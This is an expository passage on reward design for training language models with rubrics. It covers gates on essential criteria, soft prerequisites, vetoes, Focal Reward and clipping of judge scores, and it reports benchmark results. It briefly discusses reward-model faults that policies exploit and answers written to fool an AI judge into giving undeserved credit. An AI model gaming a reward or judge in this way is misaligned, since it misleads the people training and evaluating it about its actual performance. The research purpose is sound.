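By the bundle test, the two qualities are complements on the probability scale and independent on the logarithmic scale, just as bread and cheese are under √(xy) and its logarithm. A system that picks the highest-scoring answer will pick the same one on either scale. Curving each score is therefore enough to make the system favour balanced answers, even without an interaction term in the formula.

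RLHF trains on average rewards, so the scale could matter there, but its penalty for moving away from the original model turns the sum back into a product. In theory, training with that penalty makes the probability of each answer proportional to

original probability × e^(reward / strength of the penalty)

If the strength is 1 and the reward is log a + log b, the second factor is ab. An answer's probability then depends on the product of its two chances, so the qualities are complements in what the model writes.

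Wang and colleagues tested the combined reward by counting an answer as a win only if it beat the original model's typical answer on both helpfulness and harmlessness. The transformed sum did better than the best of nine weighted sums. It also did better when they skipped training and picked the highest-scoring of up to 191 existing answers. Faults in the reward models are harder to exploit this way, so they attribute most of that gain to the preference for answers that are both helpful and harmless.

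Independence is a strong assumption. If an answer has a 50 per cent chance of counting as helpful and a 50 per cent chance of counting as harmless, the chance of both could be anything from 0 to 50 per cent, but the formula always gives 25.

Curves also do nothing useful when a judge marks each criterion only as met or not met. A curve turns the two possible marks into two other numbers, so the total is still a weighted sum, with different weights. The exception is a curve that gives minus infinity for an unmet criterion, which is a veto. Rubrics with yes-or-no verdicts therefore need rules that connect the criteria.

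### Gates on essential criteria

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, used such a rule to train a model that answers questions about images. Their rubrics label each criterion as essential or additional, and the reward is

gate × (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₖsₖ)

where sᵢ is the score for criterion i, from 0 to 1. The gate is 0 if any essential criterion scores below 0.5, or if two or more are only partly met. Otherwise it is 1. A separate gate cancels the reward for endless repetition or for mixing languages. Under this rule, the answer about the man with acidic blood would earn nothing if it left out the safe dose, however well it explained the rest.

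Models trained with this method averaged between 77.7 and 78.2 on 15 benchmarks, depending on the training data. Models trained only on whether the final answer was correct averaged between 76.4 and 77.4, and the untrained model averaged 73.5. The comparison doesn't isolate the gate's effect, because the method also rewards intermediate steps, rescales the scores and uses a specially trained judge.

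Judging errors matter more with a gate. In a plain sum, a mistaken pass adds that criterion's weight to the reward, but with a gate it can release the whole reward. Yu and colleagues report that their judge was right about 95.0 per cent of individual criteria, but got every criterion right for only 87.3 per cent of answers. The judge gave undeserved credit 18.0 per cent of the time on answers written to fool it. That rose to 22.4 per cent when it was given the correct answer, and to 21.2 per cent when it decided everything itself instead of extracting values for a program to check.

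Thresholds can also deny any reward to answers that originally scored well. Before applying the gate, the method stretches the scores within each group of answers so that small differences show up. Suppose several transcriptions of a document score between 0.92 and 0.98 on an essential criterion, all above the pass mark. By the paper's formula, 0.92 becomes 0.5 and 0.98 becomes 1, so a score of 0.95 becomes 0.75, which counts as partly met. An answer with two essential criteria reduced to partly met in this way gets no reward.

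### Softer prerequisites

*Mitigating False Credit Propagation* replaces the gate with partial credit. Before training, an AI model links each criterion to any others it depends on. If criterion i has one prerequisite j, its adjusted score is

qᵢ = pᵢ × (qⱼ + (1 − qⱼ)λ)

Here pᵢ is the judge's score for criterion i, from 0 to 1, and qⱼ is the adjusted score of its prerequisite. λ is the share of credit that remains if the prerequisite fails: 0.6 for a weak prerequisite and 0.2 for a strong one. It is 0 when the criterion applies only in certain circumstances. For example, a penalty for omitting medical caveats applies only if the answer gives medical advice. A criterion with several prerequisites gets one factor for each. The reward is the weighted sum of the adjusted scores, divided by the total of the positive weights.

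Suppose the judge scores an answer 0.9 for giving the right dose, and naming the right drug is a strong prerequisite. The adjusted dose score is 0.83 if the answer also scores 0.9 for the drug, but 0.25 if it scores 0.1 for the drug. A plain sum would use 0.9 for the dose in both cases.

Multiplying out the formula gives a term in pᵢ × qⱼ, much like the pair terms that economists add to represent complements. The method needs only a few of these terms. The average HealthBench rubric has about 11 criteria, which form roughly 60 pairs, but only about 11 of those pairs are linked.

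The researchers trained two models with each rule and averaged their scores on medical, writing and legal benchmarks.

| Rule | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| Strict gates on the same links | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| Soft prerequisites | 72.6 | 73.9 |

The strict gates probably failed because judges make mistakes. In 300 human-labelled cases, strict gates kept only 23 per cent of the credit for criteria whose prerequisites the answer had in fact met, while soft prerequisites kept 65 per cent.

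Soft prerequisites help only if they link the right criteria. On the medical benchmark, they raised the score from 56.7 to 62.9, but the same number of randomly placed links lowered it to 55.8. When a criterion had several prerequisites, multiplying their factors together, so that each one matters, worked better than counting only the best-supported prerequisite (72.6 against 68.8).

Part of the improvement doesn't require a new formula. The researchers also tried writing the prerequisites into the text of the criteria, so that a single criterion might require the right dose of the right drug, and then using a plain sum. This raised the average over both models from 66.5 to 70.2, more than half the gain from soft prerequisites, which reached 73.3.

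People preferred answers from models trained with soft prerequisites over those from models trained with the plain sum in 72.9 per cent of decided comparisons. However, they judged how well the answers fitted the rubric, not whether the facts were right.

An unmet prerequisite can only reduce the credit for another criterion, so the method can't represent substitutes among desirable features. Suppose a rubric has one criterion for each of two equally good drugs, and recommending either is enough. The method would still give an answer a higher score for recommending both. The paper lists alternatives of this kind among the relations it doesn't cover.

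### Why vetoes and lowest-score rules lag behind

Huang and colleagues compared several rules using the same rubrics and the same judge. The veto, taken from *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (2025), makes the reward depend on first passing the rubric's hard rules. The minimum-score rule concentrates the weight on the lowest-scoring criterion. The fixed weights are either equal or chosen by GPT-4o for each prompt, and Focal Reward adjusts those weights during training. The table shows averages over six benchmarks, and its last two rows use the better of the two sets of weights.

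| Rule | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 33.8 | 50.0 | 54.4 |
| Veto | 40.2 | 53.7 | 61.4 |
| Minimum score | 40.6 | 54.0 | 61.3 |
| Fixed weights | 43.5 | 58.6 | 66.4 |
| Focal Reward | 45.7 | 60.0 | 68.9 |

Both strict rules did worse than fixed weights for every model. The largest model's score on AlpacaEval, a test of how well a model follows everyday instructions, fell from 63.4 before training to 57.5 with the veto and 61.1 with the minimum score.

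A likely reason is that all eight answers to a prompt often get the same reward, which was also ProRubric's problem with a single group. If the model meets an essential criterion in only 5 per cent of its answers, all eight will fail it about two-thirds of the time, and a strict veto gives them all zero. A sum can still distinguish the answers by how well they meet the other criteria.

Minimum-score rules are also sensitive to judging errors. Suppose an answer deserves 8 out of 10 on each of ten criteria, and the judge's scores have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The average score will typically be within about 0.3 points of 8. The lowest score will be about 6.5 on average and will vary by about 0.6 points between equally good answers. A model trained on the lowest score therefore learns from a noisier signal than one trained on the average.

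These results are evidence against using strict rules to raise general benchmark scores. They are weaker evidence about preventing rare, serious failures, which a veto might reduce without changing the average score much. The gap also varied by benchmark. For Qwen3-8B, about two-thirds of the veto's shortfall against the better set of fixed weights came from AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, which both test general chat. On GPQA-Diamond's science questions, the veto was only 1.1 points behind.

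### Weights that follow progress

Focal Reward changes the weights as the model improves. For each group of answers, it multiplies the weight of criterion k by

(1 − Pₖ)²

where Pₖ is the criterion's saturation, from 0 to 1. It then rescales the weights to keep their total unchanged, and a small added constant prevents any weight from reaching zero. If two criteria start with equal weights and have saturations of 0.9 and 0.5, the less saturated one ends up with 25 times the weight of the other.

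In one example, a user asked a chatbot to pretend to be Tong Chi Ming, a man living in the UK. The criterion that the answer be in the first person had a saturation of 0.55, compared with 0.80 to 0.92 for the others. If all the criteria started with equal weights, the formula would give this one 5 to 32 times the weight of each of the others. The model's best answer to this prompt scored 2 out of 10 for being in the first person after training with fixed weights, and 10 after training with Focal Reward.

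Within any one group of answers, the reward still comes from a weighted sum, so a high score on one criterion can make up for a low one on another. The diminishing returns appear over the course of training, as the criteria the model has mastered lose weight. The bread company did something similar when it asked for new ratings after every small change to the box. Ignoring the small constant, the weights match the marginal values of the utility function

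w₁[1 − (1 − P₁)³] + … + wₖ[1 − (1 − Pₖ)³]

up to a common factor. This function is additive, and each criterion's marginal value falls to zero as its saturation reaches 1. Focal Reward can therefore favour balance, as curved scores do, but it can't make one criterion a prerequisite for another.

Continually updating the weights seems essential to Focal Reward. With Qwen2.5-7B, the method averaged 48.6 on the four general benchmarks, against 46.1 for equal fixed weights. When the researchers calculated the new weights once and then froze them, the average was 46.0.

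Focal Reward also improved results on the hardest criteria, as it was designed to do. On general prompts, 47.4 per cent of Qwen2.5-7B's answers passed these criteria, compared with 39.2 per cent under fixed weights. The share that passed the easiest criteria was almost the same, and the answers were about 20 per cent shorter.

Because saturation depends on the judge's calibration, Focal Reward can give extra weight to the wrong criteria. An impossible criterion, for example, never becomes saturated, so it keeps a high weight throughout training. If every answer gets the same low score on it, the weight doesn't affect their ranking. But if the judge's scores on it vary at random, Focal Reward amplifies the noise.

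### Unequal scores from the same judge

A rule for combining criteria can also fail because the judge's scores for different criteria aren't comparable. Fan and colleagues found that a criterion has more influence if it has a larger "gain", their term for the gap between the judge's average scores for answers that meet it and answers that don't. Rescaling the scores to make every gain equal therefore seems a natural fix.

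Fan and colleagues tried this with the true labels, which a real training system wouldn't have, and it made the rankings worse. With Mistral-7B as the judge, the share of answer groups ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3 to 70.3 per cent. The reason is that each score is the sum of three parts:

score = baseline + gain × (1 if the criterion is met, 0 if not) + error

Dividing a criterion's score by its gain also divides the error in that score. A criterion with a gain of 20 and a typical error of 3 has an error of 0.15 after rescaling, while one with a gain of 2 and a typical error of 1 has an error of 0.5. The criterion that the judge finds hardest to assess now adds the most noise to the total. Turning every score into a yes or a no was far worse, with 31.4 per cent of groups ranked correctly, largely because so many answers tied.

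Their own method keeps the differences in gain but limits extreme scores. For each group of answers, it sorts all the scores into a low cluster and a high cluster and finds the median of each. It then raises any score below the low median to that median and lowers any score above the high median to that median. If the medians are −8 and 12, a score of 30 becomes 12, a score of −25 becomes −8, and a score of 5 is unchanged.

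Clipping the scores raised the share of correctly ranked groups from 75.3 to 77.2 per cent. With a stronger judge and a harder dataset, the share rose from 37.0 to 42.1 per cent. On one held-out test with the stronger judge, however, the raw scores did slightly better (81.6 against 81.0). Clipping had a larger effect when the scores were used as a training reward. Mistral-7B scored 43.3 on a writing benchmark before training, 45.8 after training on raw scores and 52.2 after training on clipped ones, with the trained results averaged over three runs.

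Clipping limits the effect of a very low score, whereas the Inada transformation increases it. Either can be right, depending on what the scores mean. Fan and colleagues use the log-odds that the judge assigns to "yes" over "no", so an extreme score reflects the judge's confidence rather than the seriousness of the fault. They also define the correct ranking by the number of criteria each answer meets, so every failure should count equally. Maura-Rivero and colleagues treat a very low harmlessness score as a sign of a dangerous answer, which no amount of helpfulness should make up for.

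### Agents that saw the right reward

A well-shaped reward helps only if the agent acts on it. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) put language models in charge of simple simulations to test whether the models would act on such rewards. They didn't train the models on the rewards. At each of 100 steps, the model read a description of the situation, the full history and its latest reward for each objective, and replied with one or two numbers.

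In one simulation, the model had to keep a bodily quantity near a target. Each unit it consumed earned 1 point, but a level 11 units above the target incurred a 110-point penalty. In another, the model could add up to 10 units per step to two stocks, which started at 110 and 120. The reward for each stock was logarithmic, so each extra unit earned less, and a penalty discouraged imbalance between the stocks. On the tenth step, a model that put everything into the larger stock would earn about 4.7 points from that stock and lose 54 to the penalty.

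Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini each did ten runs of every simulation. Some runs went well to the end. In many others, the model acted sensibly for tens of steps and then drifted, sometimes pushing a quantity far past its target or maximising one objective while neglecting another. Other kinds of failure included GPT-4o mini's tendency to let the stock of a renewable resource grow to its limit and then harvest too little.

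The context window was far from full when these failures began, so the models hadn't run out of room for the history. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that the models had started copying their own earlier actions instead of responding to the results. The models could wait when they had one quantity to control but had trouble waiting when they had two, even though the two were independent.

The researchers identified many of these patterns by reading the logs and had no automatic test for them. Both models date from 2024, so the experiment is now mainly of historical interest and can't show how often current agents drift this way.
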